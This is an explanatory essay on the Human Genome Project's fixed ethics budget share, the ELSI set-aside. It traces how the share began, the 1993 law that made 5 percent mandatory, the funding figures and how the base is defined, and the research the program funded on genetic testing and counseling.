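# The Human Genome Project's Ethics Set-Aside: A Fixed Budget Share for Studying a Technology's Risks

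## How the genome project came to fund the study of its own consequences

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was a publicly funded international effort, running from 1990 to 2003, to map and sequence human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's main funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the project in the United States. Both reserved a fixed share of their genome money for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of the work, a field known as ELSI. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, call this set-aside the first of its kind in a major American science initiative. It began at 3 percent, and in 1993 Congress made 5 percent a legal minimum for the NIH. Some people who want AI developers to reserve a fixed fraction of their resources for safety now cite the set-aside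 as a precedent.

### The project and the fears about it

The human genome is all the DNA in a human cell, about six feet of it, in a four-letter chemical code. Geneticists map it by locating genes and other landmarks along the chromosomes, and sequence it by reading the letters in order. In *The Gene Wars*, Cook-Deegan (1994) likened the work to building roads for genetic exploration, since it would produce maps and methods for other researchers to use. (Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician, had worked on a report about the project for Congress and then advised the NIH, so he writes partly as a participant.) People cited a cost of $3 billion over ten or twenty years before anyone could estimate it properly. Besides the human sequence, the project's goals included databases, tools for analysis, the sequences of simpler organisms such as yeast and the fruit fly, and work on ethical, legal and social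 issues (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Human Genome Project*).

The DOE became involved in genetics through its work on radiation. In December 1984 it sponsored a meeting in Utah on whether new DNA methods could detect extra mutations among survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, and the scientists there concluded that they could not at any feasible scale. But Charles DeLisi, who soon afterwards took over the DOE's health research office, read a draft report on the same problem and had the idea for a dedicated sequencing project. Cook-Deegan (1991) recounts in *The Human Genome Project* that James Wyngaarden, the NIH's director, heard of the plan in 1986 and thought it was "like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber". The NIH then built a program of its own. In the autumn of 1988, with a bill before Congress that would have settled the matter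 for them, the two agencies signed an agreement to cooperate. The DOE set up genome centers at its national laboratories, while the NIH mostly paid university researchers through grants.

Some of the public unease about the project came from the history of eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Eugenics had supplied the rationale for state sterilization programs in the United States and had inspired the Holocaust, and scientists and physicians had taken part in both. In Europe, worry about that past delayed approval of a genome program by a year. People also feared that insurers and employers would use genetic tests to turn applicants away.

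Huntington's disease showed how a genetic test could affect a family when there was no treatment. The disease is inherited and fatal, and it destroys control of movement and then the mind. In 1983 a group led by James Gusella found a DNA marker close to the gene, which made it possible to predict who in an affected family would fall ill. Researchers took another decade to find the gene itself. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist who helped organize the search, had lost her mother to the disease, so she and her sister each had a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene. Her father pointed out that if both took the test, there was a three in four chance that at least one would get bad news. Most people eligible for the test declined it after counseling, according to *A New Social Contract*, the chapter on the project's ethics program in Cook-Deegan's book.

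The HGP promised many more such tests, well before the corresponding cures. It is less clear whether this gap made genetics morally special. Eric Juengst pointed out in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that doctors had coped with similar gaps between diagnosis and treatment, from HIV testing to cholesterol screening, without treating them as a special issue. Juengst, a philosopher, had been the first chief of the NIH's ELSI program, so he had no obvious reason to downplay its subject.

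### The 1988 reports and a reporter's question

Two bodies studied in advance whether the country should undertake the project. The National Research Council, which is the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, both published reports in 1988 that included sections on ethics. They foresaw commercial control of genetic science and the use of test results to stigmatize people or shut them out of opportunities. They also feared that outside social agendas, or the values of the professionals offering the tests, would limit the choices of the people being tested.

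Politicians had raised the matter too. In 1986 and 1987 Edwin Froelich, a physician on the staff of Senator Orrin Hatch, summoned officials of both agencies to ask whether the research would lead to more prenatal diagnosis and abortion. He made clear that the NIH's program would be in danger without explicit attention to ethics. Senator Barbara Mikulski worried in 1988 that the science would advance much faster than policy. Inside the NIH, John Fletcher, the head of bioethics at its clinical center, wrote that the project's planners needed a plan for examining these issues. But according to Juengst, nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for the work.

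Wyngaarden had chosen James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953, to lead the NIH's genome effort. At the press conference on his appointment, in October 1988, Watson said in response to a reporter's question that the program would spend some of its own money on studying the social effects of genetics. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said. He had not consulted anyone else at the NIH. Juengst gives the share of the budget as 3 to 5 percent, Cook-Deegan gives it as about 3 percent, and Watson later remembered it as 3 percent. None of these accounts mentions a calculation behind the figure.

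The set-aside was Watson's decision, though many people have since assumed that Congress imposed it. Juengst calls this a common misapprehension and says that the appropriations subcommittee responsible for the NIH's budget was as surprised and skeptical as the biomedical researchers were. He was defending a program he had run, but Cook-Deegan, who was working for a congressional commission at the time, also credits the decision to Watson alone. The mistake is easy to make because the 1993 law made the practice mandatory, and later accounts tend to merge the two events. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014), written for the NIH's own genome institute, says that the program began in 1990 and that Congress approved it afterwards.

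### From an answer to two programs

Three weeks after taking office, Watson attended a genome conference in Valencia, where Wexler was at dinner with him, Wyngaarden and others as they discussed whom to appoint as advisers. They wanted her mainly for her knowledge of human genetics, but when the NIH's advisory committee divided into groups, she was the only member with the standing to lead one on ethics, law and social policy. The group began in January 1989. The committee also agreed to give 3 percent of the NIH genome budget to the group's activities and a research program.

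The first call for grant applications followed in March 1989. It listed five broad questions: what concerns the project raised for individuals and society, which ethical and legal questions needed answers, what could be learned from precedents, what policies were possible and with what advantages and drawbacks, and how to inform and involve the public. The proposals were just as broad. Many were for a conference on everything, and the NIH eventually paid for ten such conferences. Bettie Graham, who was running the grants until the NIH could hire someone permanent, admitted that the staff had little experience in the area and said, "we need a point of reference." Wexler's group provided one at its first formal meeting, in September 1989, when it replaced the five questions with nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, testing where no therapy exists, and what counts as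 health or disease.

Meanwhile the two agencies were writing a joint plan for the project's first five years. Their advisers had agreed on its outline at a retreat in August 1989, but the DOE had still promised no money for ethics when Senator Al Gore held a hearing on the project on November 9. Watson described the NIH's commitment and Gore praised it. As Robert Wood, acting head of the DOE's health research office, began to read his prepared statement, Gore asked his staff and Cook-Deegan whether the DOE had made a similar promise. They could not remember one, so Gore interrupted Wood to ask. Wood first answered that the NIH's work would cover the issues, then said no when Gore pressed him.

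Gore told the DOE official that "whether you set aside the money or not will be a signal" of how seriously to take the department, and asked for "a comparable commitment of money" in the joint plan, as Dolan and colleagues quote him. Senator John Kerry supported Gore, and the DOE set aside 3 percent. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, write that Congress provided the DOE's set-aside, but Cook-Deegan, who watched it happen, describes a senator shaming an official in public and warning of more hearings. Juengst writes that the DOE "was embarrassed" into paying. Watson volunteered the NIH's share, while the DOE committed its share under political pressure, without a law requiring it.

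The finished plan gave the ELSI work two goals: to develop programs for understanding the project's implications, and to define the major issues and develop initial policy options for them. The NIH would fund the work through its ordinary grant process, in which outside scholars apply and expert reviewers judge the applications. The share of its genome budget set aside for ELSI would rise from 3 to 5 percent over three years.

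Congress also influenced the program's direction. At hearings on the 1991 budget in early 1990, Representative David Obey told Watson that genome research might best wait until genetic information was better protected. He then added language to the committee's report that required the NIH to develop policy options for preventing the misuse of genetic tests. Wexler's group had been arguing over whether to work on policy as well as steer research, and Obey's intervention tipped the balance toward the members who wanted to do both.

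The HGP officially began on October 1, 1990, and in November the agencies announced a Joint Working Group on Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues, the ELSI Working Group, chaired by Wexler. It was to guide both grant programs, run task forces and conferences, and coordinate the policy work. Its early members included the geneticist Victor McKusick, the law professor Patricia King, Cook-Deegan, and Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard biologist known for attacking claims that an extra Y chromosome made men criminal. None of them was on the NIH's staff, though the group met under the agencies' authority until 1997. Juengst ran the grants at the NIH. The smaller DOE program, first led by Michael Yesley, a lawyer at the Los Alamos laboratory, concentrated on privacy, the fair use of genetic information, and public education.

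### Why Watson did it

In June 1990 Watson described his plans to the directors of the NIH's institutes, and a senior official, whom Juengst does not name, asked why he wanted to subsidize "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that, for better or worse, the cat was out of the bag, since the public was already worried. "But why inflate the cat?" the official said. "Why put the cat on TV?" Some scientists thought the ethics program wasted scarce research money and could turn the public against them if it drew attention.

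Critics of the project suspected the reverse, that the ethics money was a smokescreen or a way of buying off potential troublemakers. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group that grew out of the 1970s debate over gene splicing, announced that it would not seek the NIH's money, to keep its views independent. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed the NIH program from the 1990s, mention the theory that the money was clever public relations by Watson. He gave the theory some support in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, an American organization that records the recollections of prominent people. He said that genetics must not acquire a "creepy feeling", and that a project meant to fight genetic disease could not be perceived as making life worse for people who have it. But if this was public relations, the official's complaint shows that people with the same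 interest in good publicity thought it was a blunder.

The idea that ethics money was needed to win political support for the project has better circumstantial evidence. The HGP needed billions of dollars from Congress, and Froelich had already issued his warning. In a speech at UCLA in December 1988, Watson argued for complete candor about how others could abuse genetic information, and for proposing laws against it, because "we certainly don't want to mislead Congress". The subcommittee's surprise is evidence against the idea. Legislators had asked for attention to the issues, which a few meetings and a report might have satisfied, but nobody had asked for a share of the budget. Cook-Deegan adds that the conversations on Capitol Hill had little to do with the planning at either agency until late 1989. Political need explains why Watson had to say something about ethics, but it does not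 explain the 3 percent share.

Juengst offers a less cynical version of the self-interest explanation. More people will accept genetic research and use its results if society has rules that protect them from harm by genetic information. On this view, public fear was another obstacle to the project, like slow sequencing machines. Watson's complaint in 1988 that people "are afraid of genetic knowledge instead of seeing it as an opportunity" fits this view well.

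There is also evidence that Watson acted from conscience. His generation of molecular biologists had lived through the debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes between species, when scientists halted their own experiments in the 1970s until they could judge the hazards. Many of them remembered this as a success. Watson told the Academy of Achievement that he had promised the 3 percent "without thinking" but also "without being forced to do it by someone else", and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade. He spoke of a "genetic underclass" of people with the bad luck to inherit harmful genes. Cook-Deegan, one of the next speakers at UCLA, had to get over his surprise before he spoke, because this was not the man he knew from *The Double Helix*, Watson's memoir of discovering DNA's structure.

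However, the Daily Bruin (2000), UCLA's student newspaper, reported Watson as saying that the project had spent 3 percent on ethical discussion at the start, and that "Only now do I think we have an ethical problem". In 1988 he had said that real dilemmas about the privacy of DNA already existed. The interview and the student report are both recollections from years later, so his 1988 statements deserve more weight. Those statements mention the dilemmas and the public's fear of genetics almost together, so he probably did not separate the two himself.

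Watson did not give a considered rationale until 1992, in an essay he wrote with Juengst. They argued that science affects society and also depends on its laws, professional norms and opinions, so a scientist who plans properly has to anticipate both. Because the genome project was such basic science, they expected its effects to be broad and thought the time to consider them was at the start. Juengst concedes that Watson's answers when Congress questioned him in 1990 had been "earnest, but anecdotal and programmatic", which makes the essay a justification worked out after the decision. He also acknowledges that it assumes genome research and the knowledge it yields are good in themselves. The program could therefore ask how to do the research responsibly, but not whether the HGP was a better use of public money than something else.

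## The share: five percent of what, and how much money that was

The NIH calculates the set-aside on a smaller sum than the genome project's whole budget, though most accounts describe it as 5 percent of that budget. Even the U.S. Department of Energy's web page *HGP Research Area* gives the share as 3 to 5 percent of the two agencies' "annual HGP budgets". Juengst first writes that Watson set aside a share of the project's budget, but a few pages later in the same essay he writes that the planned rise to 5 percent applied to the grant-making money of the NIH's genome center.

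That center became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997 and still runs the program. According to NHGRI's guide for applicants, *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, the share is taken from the institute's "extramural program budget", the money it pays to researchers outside the agency, mostly at universities. NHGRI spent more than a quarter of its 2023 budget on its own laboratories and staff.

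### The 1993 law

Congress made the share compulsory in the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act, which became Public Law 103-43 on June 10, 1993. The provision is now in title 42 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a) gives the institute the general purpose of characterizing "the structure and function of the human genome", which includes reviewing and funding research proposals, telling the public about advances, and funding work on the project's "ethical and legal issues", including patents. Subsection (c) requires the director to make at least 5 percent of "the amounts appropriated to carry out subsection (a) for a fiscal year" available for the proposals on ethical and legal issues.

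The provision does not contain the word "extramural". On a literal reading, the five percent applies to nearly the whole appropriation, because the institute's own scientists also study the structure and function of the genome. NHGRI's narrower reading is defensible, since the listed activities lean toward planning and funding other people's research, but Congress wrote only that the purpose "includes" those activities. In 2023 the ELSI program received $23.5 million, while five percent of NHGRI's whole budget would have been $33.0 million.

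Congress has had chances to settle the point. In its *Congressional Justification FY 2025*, which supports its budget request, NHGRI tells legislators that the program gets 5 percent of the institute's "research budget", which is vaguer still. When Congress amended the provision in 2007, it only renumbered it and changed "Center" to "Institute". It kept the 5 percent and the reference to "the genome project", which had ended four years earlier.

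The director may go below 5 percent in a given year only by certifying to a House and a Senate committee that too few proposals on the ethical issues meet the NIH's requirements, which include peer review. A director would have had trouble certifying this in the early years. According to NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, which covers 1990 to 1995, applications rose from just over 20 in the first year to an average of 75 a year afterwards, and the program could fund only 20 to 25 percent of those it accepted for review.

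### How the share rose

The NIH raised the share to 5 percent under its own plan before Congress fixed it at that level by law. According to NHGRI's review, the share was 3 percent in fiscal 1990, 4.7 percent in 1991 and an average of 5.1 percent from 1992 to 1995. (A federal fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.) Dolan and colleagues date the arrival at 5 percent to 1991, probably because of rounding, but either date precedes the law.

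The program's budget grew about fourfold between 1990 and 1995, from $1.57 million to $6.3 million, more because the genome budget grew than because the program's share of it rose. The genome budget grew to about 2.4 times its 1990 size, while the rise in the share from 3 to 5.1 percent would by itself have increased the program's money by 70 percent.

The DOE's share stayed at 3 percent, and the 1993 law did not apply to it. Juengst says this was 3 percent of the department's genome research funding. Dolan and colleagues say it was 3 percent of the budget of the office that ran the department's health and environmental research, which had other work besides the genome. Juengst's version is more plausible, because Gore had been asking about the genome plan when he pressed the department for a commitment. In 2000, outside advisers reported that one person was running the DOE's program and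 recommended hiring more people. The DOE later closed the program.

### The amounts

The table gives the published figures for single years and the totals for the first decade. Dolan and colleagues supply the totals, the 2016 amount and the figures for 2018 to 2021. The other ELSI amounts come from NHGRI's review and guide for applicants, and the whole-institute budgets come from NHGRI's 2025 budget justification. The bases for 1990 and 1995 are approximate because they are calculated from the reported shares, with the 1992 to 1995 average share used for 1995.

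| Fiscal year | ELSI money | Extramural base | Share of extramural base | Whole NHGRI budget | Share of whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million | about $52 million | 3% | – | – |
| 1995 | $6.3 million | about $124 million | 5.1% | – | – |
| Total to end of 1999, NIH | over $58 million | – | – | – | – |
| Total to end of 1999, DOE | $18.2 million | DOE genome research money | 3% | – | – |
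| 2016 | $18.9 million | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | $21 million | $391 million | 5.4% | – | – |
| 2019 | $21 million | $405 million | 5.2% | – | – |
| 2020 | $22 million | $430 million | 5.1% | – | – |
| 2021 | $23 million | $437 million | 5.3% | $614.2 million | 3.7% |
| 2023 | $23.53 million | $481.3 million | 4.9% | $660.5 million | 3.6% |

The 2023 row seems to put NHGRI below its legal minimum. The base in that row is the sum of the grants, training awards and contracts in the justification, and the institute probably leaves something out of its own base. It may exclude the $17.7 million of grants to small businesses, which a separate law requires the NIH to reserve. Without them the share is 5.1 percent. That exclusion is a guess, but $23.53 million is 5 percent of $471 million, so if the institute met the minimum, its base was no larger than that.

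The annual sum grew fifteenfold from 1990 to 2023. Consumer prices more than doubled, so the real increase was about sixfold. Most of the money goes to projects that researchers propose themselves. In 2023 these projects received $13.8 million, and another $2.6 million paid for training. About $5 million went to work that NHGRI had initiated, such as its ELSI research centers, a website for the field and a regular conference. ELSI studies inside larger genome projects received $0.7 million.

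### What the base leaves out

The largest omission from the base for the five percent is NHGRI's in-house research, which cost $134.7 million in 2023. Management and support, also left out, cost another $44.5 million. The institute's budget can therefore grow while its ELSI minimum shrinks. NHGRI's 2025 request was $3.2 million above its 2023 budget, but it moved money toward the institute's own laboratories, and grants, training and contracts together would fall by $5.8 million. Five percent of that is about $290,000, a small sum, but the ELSI program could lose it without anyone deciding to cut the program.

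Most of the NIH's budget is also outside the base used to calculate the 5 percent. NHGRI has about 1.4 percent of the agency's budget, and it pays only for research that applies across many diseases. The NIH sends proposals on a particular disease to the institute responsible for that disease, as NHGRI's acting director, Carolyn Hutter, explains in *Inside Extramural* (2026). Funding for a study of the genetics of breast cancer or schizophrenia therefore doesn't increase the ELSI program's share. Other institutes have voluntarily shared the cost of some ELSI grants.

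Companies contribute nothing to the set-aside, since the law binds only NHGRI's director. They develop and sell many of the tests that made people worry about insurers and employers, but their spending does not affect the set-aside's size.

The 3 and 5 percent figures slightly understate what the NIH and the DOE spent on ELSI. In the 1990s the agencies also paid for the activities of the ELSI Working Group, their joint panel of outside advisers, from their administrative budgets, in addition to the money set aside for grants.

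### Money and staff since 2025

NHGRI's guide gives ELSI amounts only through 2023. Evidence for later years comes from the institute's total budget and from its officials and advisers.

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27.9 billion for the NIH and, according to NHGRI's budget page, proposed merging NHGRI into the National Institute of General Medical Sciences. Congress instead gave the NIH $47.5 billion and NHGRI $663.2 million, according to *Director's Update*, which Hutter (2026) presented to the institute's advisory council in May. NHGRI was working with the same amount in early 2024. The administration has requested $620 million for NHGRI for 2027, a cut of 6.5 percent. If the ELSI program still receives 3.6 percent of NHGRI's budget, it has about $23.6 million in 2026 and would get about $22.1 million in 2027 under the request.

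A merger would have threatened the program more than a cut of that size, because the program must receive at least 5 percent of what Congress appropriates for one institute's purposes. Without the institute, there might have been no separate appropriation to take 5 percent of, unless Congress rewrote the provision.

The institute's staff fared worse than its budget. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent, announced mass layoffs aimed at offices for communications, policy and education. NHGRI's communications office closed on April 2, as did the program that kept the HGP archive. Zachary Utz, the program's archivist, writes in Contingent Magazine's *The Losses* that the closure left the archive inaccessible to the public. The 1993 law includes communicating advances to the public among its six activities, but it doesn't reserve a percentage of the budget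 for it.

The loss also affected the ELSI program. Its outside advisers, the Genomics and Society Working Group, met twice in the year to May 2026 instead of quarterly as usual. They reported in NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) that the institute could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep one. They suggested reaching researchers through professional societies, journal articles and "office hours". They also thought it imperative for NHGRI to tell researchers that it values ELSI work and still has money for it, presumably because some applicants had begun to doubt this.

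Hutter writes that in 2025 and 2026 NHGRI increasingly committed a grant's full budget at the start instead of year by year, partly so that a smaller grants management staff could handle the work. If the ELSI program does the same, its 5 percent will start fewer projects at first, because all the funding for a four-year grant will come out of one year's budget.

Some evidence suggests that the program has kept its standing at NHGRI. In line with an NIH-wide policy, NHGRI is issuing fewer calls for proposals on particular topics, and it has let calls on complex traits and genomic medicine lapse. But in May 2026 it proposed to renew the ELSI calls with only minor wording changes (NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026)).

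### Protection from bargaining, and its price

The main argument for a fixed share is that supporters of the work don't have to win the money again every year. The ELSI program had opponents inside the NIH from the start, and in an ordinary budget round it would have competed with laboratories that could promise genes and maps. The comparison with the DOE gives this argument some support. Both agencies began at 3 percent. The NIH's share rose to 5 percent, became required by law and has lasted more than thirty years, while the DOE's was never required by law, never rose, and ended. The comparison is imperfect because the DOE is not a health agency and had less reason to stay in human genetics after 2003. Still, the NIH program also outlived the HGP, whose implications it was set up to study.

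A fixed percentage also lets ELSI funding grow with the genome budget, without anyone having to argue that more sequencing means more consequences to examine. This helped in the early 1990s, when the budget was rising fast. But a cut to genome research would reduce the ELSI money too, even though the tests already in use would raise the same questions.

The drawback of this security is that the minimum has become the usual amount. Congress wrote "not less than 5 percent", so any director could have spent more. But the program's share averaged 5.1 percent from 1992 to 1995 and 5.2 percent from 2018 to 2021, when it received between $0.5 million and $1.5 million above the minimum each year on a base of around $400 million. The guide for applicants calls the money "the 5% set-aside". Because 5 percent satisfied the law and needed no justification, an official who wanted to spend 8 percent would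 have had to argue against the accepted figure.

The floor probably gave the program more money than it would otherwise have had, while also making increases unlikely. NHGRI describes the floor as unique among the NIH's institutes and centers, which suggests that directors don't set aside 5 percent when they are free to choose.

### Whether anyone worked out the number

Neither the 5 percent nor Watson's original 3 percent was based on a calculation. Juengst gives reasons for spending something on ethics, but none of them implies a particular sum. He cites an article by Edward Larson titled "Half a Tithe for Ethics", an apt comparison because a tithe is a tenth only by custom.

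One way to set the share would be to estimate how much harm genetic information might do and how much of it research could prevent. That would have been very hard in 1990, when most genetic tests did not exist. A cruder way is to ask how much good work was waiting for money, which is roughly the standard Congress put into the exemption. If 5.1 percent of the base paid for a fifth to a quarter of the early applications, paying for all of them at the same average cost would have taken roughly 20 to 25 percent. That is an upper limit, since reviewers must have rejected some proposals as weak. But it suggests that the NIH could have spent a good deal more than 5 percent in the early 1990s before it ran out of applicants.

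Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly chaired the ELSI Working Group in 1996, called the "growing gap between diagnostic information and therapeutic capacity" a time bomb. He thought it was absurd to give 95 percent to mapping and sequencing and 5 percent to the social consequences. "What about 50:50?" he asked, as Dolan and colleagues quote him. On the 1995 figures, half of the base would have been about $62 million a year, ten times what the program received and at least twice the cost of funding every application. The extra money would have drawn in some new applicants, but the program could hardly have spent that much on academic grants alone. It would also have needed to fund other work, such as genetic counseling or public consultation.

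Equal shares would also have been arbitrary. Sequencing needed costly machines and large laboratories, while a legal or philosophical study mostly needs salaries, so the ratio of the two budgets is a poor measure of their relative importance. Duster's better point is that the share should follow the problems facing doctors, insurers and families, which grew with every new test. Those problems depend on how many people use genetic information, but the set-aside depends on how much one institute spends on research. The problems can therefore grow faster than the set-aside, particularly as sequencing becomes cheaper and the same research budget yields far more information about far more people.

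Other critics thought even 5 percent was a lot compared with what everyone else was spending on bioethics. NHGRI's review describes the program as the largest single-source investment in bioethical research. At a workshop in 1991, someone asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the HGP would distort research in molecular biology, and he answered that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics". Juengst concedes that the funding might draw scholars to genetic questions that did not deserve priority, but adds that this was not a problem for genome scientists, who wanted the best people working on their issues. Fabi and Goldberg, whom Dolan and colleagues cite, have since made a stronger criticism. They argue that when funders of bioethics concentrate on genetics and other new technologies, they neglect the needs of much of society, and that most of the harm falls on people of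 color.

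## The research the program paid for and its effects on clinics and laboratories

In 1990 the NIH invited proposals for ELSI research on nine topics, which Dolan and colleagues list:

- fairness in the use of genetic information in insurance, employment, criminal justice, schooling, adoption and the military
- how individuals and society respond to genetic information about particular people
- privacy, including who owns and controls the information
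- genetic counseling, including testing for conditions with no treatment
- decisions about having children
- the introduction of genetics into ordinary medical practice
- past misuses of genetics, especially eugenics
- commercialization, including patents
- philosophical questions, such as what counts as disease and how far genes determine a life

By 1995 the program had four priorities instead: the privacy and fair use of genetic information, "clinical integration" (bringing genetic tests into medical care), the ethics of genetics research itself, and education. Research ethics was added late. Wexler's working group left it out of the policy priorities it chose in 1990, and Juengst writes that it was not among the topics offered to grant applicants either. Scientists and members of patients' groups raised it in February 1991, at one of the broad early conferences that critics of the program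 mocked.

ELSI research overlapped with bioethics but covered fewer subjects. Bioethicists also write about the care of the dying, for example, while the program paid only for work connected with genetics. In 2000 its advisers told it to leave human cloning and stem cells to other bodies. The program funded lawyers, historians, sociologists, nurses and physicians as well as philosophers, and their methods ranged from legal analysis to surveys and randomized trials.

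ELSI researchers mostly proposed their own questions, so the program's direction came "from the bottom up", as the Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1993. The program therefore differed from technology assessment, in which an agency studies a new technology for legislators or officials, as that office did for Congress. The program could not approve a test or forbid an experiment, so its research changed clinics and laboratories only when professional societies, ethics review boards or scientists chose to act on it.

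### Early projects and the complaint of speculation

Besides the broad conferences, the first grants paid mostly for scholars writing on general questions. Historians studied the eugenics movement, lawyers worked on discrimination, and philosophers considered whether people might one day enhance their children's genes. Dorothy Nelkin's study of the image of the gene in popular culture led to her book *The DNA Mystique*. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* (2000) reported that some of the earliest grants produced few tangible results. The two agencies' advisory councils had appointed the group's eight experts to examine their grants. The group judged the programs favorably overall, though its chair, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, had an ELSI grant himself, for a database of bioethics literature.

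Boyer and McEwen argue in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the projects dismissed as most speculative often became the most influential. Many scientists and policymakers had thought the early work was too far from existing genetics to affect how anyone used it. For example, work on enhancement and on altering the germline, the DNA that passes to future generations, seemed fanciful in the early 1990s. It now informs the debate over CRISPR, a tool that makes editing genes much easier. The subject did turn out to matter, but Boyer and McEwen ran the program, and they name no rule or decision that this work has shaped. They do regard the early work on discrimination as a foundation for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008.

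Dolan and colleagues describe a more serious version of the complaint, that researchers who must study the implications of something that doesn't exist yet may exaggerate the harm it could do. Critics call the result "ethics hype" and say it misinforms the public, leads to bad policy and turns people against promising research.

The program moved toward more practical work after 1993, when Francis Collins succeeded Watson. Collins, a physician and geneticist who had worked on inherited breast cancer, wanted it to deal with practical matters first. Juengst, who left the program soon after Collins arrived, complained that staff had to defend historical and philosophical projects at increasing length even after expert reviewers had approved them.

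### Carrier tests for cystic fibrosis

The first large practical project, on cystic fibrosis, had begun before Collins arrived. The disease damages the lungs and digestion, and a child develops it only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the same gene. Someone with one faulty copy is a healthy carrier. Between 1 in 25 and 1 in 30 people of northern European descent are carriers, according to *Direct-to-consumer carrier screening for cystic fibrosis via a hospital website*. When both parents are carriers, each pregnancy has a 1 in 4 chance of producing a child with the disease. If 1 in 25 people are carriers, the disease affects about 1/25 × 1/25 × 1/4 of births, or 1 in 2,500.

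After researchers found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, doctors could in principle offer carrier testing to everyone, but most experts thought they were not ready to. Carrier screening for sickle-cell disease in the 1970s had gone badly, and researchers knew little about whether people wanted a cystic fibrosis test or how they would react to the result. In 1991 the NIH called for studies of these questions, and the main professional society for human genetics urged doctors to be cautious about carrier testing until the results were in. Boyer and McEwen count seven funded studies, while NHGRI counted eight in its review of the program's first years.

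The teams gave people real tests in a research setting and compared ways of explaining them. They also met regularly as a consortium, partly to avoid duplicating each other's work. According to NHGRI, the general population was much less interested in the test than the teams had expected. People knew little about genetics or cystic fibrosis, but videos and brochures could teach them enough. Most of those who took the test showed no undue anxiety. This partly counters the complaint about hype, since the researchers had looked for psychological harm and reported little.

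Later research also found that fewer people take carrier tests than say they are interested. *Integrating preconception carrier screening into public health*, which describes a pilot program in Spain, reports that stated interest in earlier studies ranged from 32 to 80 percent and uptake from 8 to 50 percent. In the pilot, 77 percent of the women invited by text message expressed interest and 50.8 percent eventually took the test. That uptake is high compared with earlier studies, and only one woman declined because she was anxious about the result. The way a health service offers the test probably has a large effect on how many people take it, so the public's low interest in the early 1990s was not fixed.

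In April 1997 an independent panel at an NIH conference reviewed the consortium's data, heard other experts and issued recommendations. NHGRI then worked with the professional colleges of obstetricians and of medical geneticists on guidelines covering laboratory standards, patient education and consent. Carrier screening entered routine American care in 2001, ten years after the NIH had called for the studies. Boyer and McEwen regard this as the first time ELSI research directly informed clinical policy, which is plausible because the panel worked from the consortium's results.

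But most countries have not made this screening part of routine care, although their health officials had access to the same studies. The research showed how to offer the test without causing distress. The decision to offer it to everyone also depended on what a health system would pay for and how its doctors viewed prenatal diagnosis.

The consortium also set a precedent inside the NIH, which Juengst describes as the principle of judging a new genetic service by its effects on patients and families as well as by its accuracy and safety. The NIH's institutes for heart disease, mental health and child health soon began similar research.

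### Tests for cancer risk

The cystic fibrosis studies started two years after researchers found the gene, partly because the ELSI program did not exist when they found it. The NIH tried to start earlier on inherited cancer, and issued its call for studies in 1994, after scientists had found several genes for colon cancer but before they had found one for breast cancer. Cancer testing was a harder subject than carrier testing because a woman with a cancer mutation runs a high risk of illness herself, and in the mid-1990s her doctor had little guidance on what to do about it. Collins had helped search for the breast cancer gene, and Juengst reports that Collins felt he had exposed thousands of women to possible discrimination.

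Fifteen teams began meeting annually in 1994, and five more joined in 1997 and 1998. They studied the psychological and medical effects of testing in families with inherited breast, ovarian or colon cancer. Individual teams published more than thirty papers, and the consortium published three joint papers in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. The joint papers gave guidance on obtaining informed consent for cancer testing and following up people who carried a mutation. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group judged that this guidance "would almost certainly not have occurred", or would have been less careful, without the consortium.

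The paper on follow-up care for breast cancer had 142 citations by early 2000, more than any other ELSI publication the group checked. The group admitted that citations are a poor measure of a paper's effect on practice, since they count the researchers who used it, not the doctors who followed it. Still, a joint paper from the consortium in a leading medical journal was likely to reach doctors, who could not easily have drawn the same advice from many separate studies.

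The program's surveys suggested that doctors and nurses would need help with genetics. One found that physicians' knowledge of genetics was improving but still deficient, and that primary care physicians tended to tell patients which test to have, whereas genetic counselors are trained to lay out the options. Nurses were already caring for people with genetic disorders but had little confidence in their own knowledge. Another survey found that patients and other consumers were more likely than health professionals to have heard of the HGP.

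Advice alone did not always change practice. In 1994 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, published *Assessing Genetic Risks*, a study that the NIH and the DOE had paid for. It made the controversial recommendation that hospitals obtain informed consent even for routine newborn screening. It also called for better genetics training, but Juengst wrote that it was not clear anyone was listening.

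In 1997 NHGRI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a workshop on whether to test whole populations for hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. The workshop's recommendations helped shape a five-year study that NHGRI sponsored with the NIH's heart institute. The study cost more than $30 million, about half of what the NIH program had spent on all its ELSI grants in its first decade.

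### Family studies and stored samples

Geneticists looking for a disease gene often study a large family spread over several states. In the early 1990s, the federal rules on research with human subjects did not cover the questions these studies raised, such as whether a researcher could ask a patient to recruit her cousins, or whether participants had a right to early and unreliable results. At a meeting in June 1992, research groups discovered that each had its own answers and that some of them disagreed strongly.

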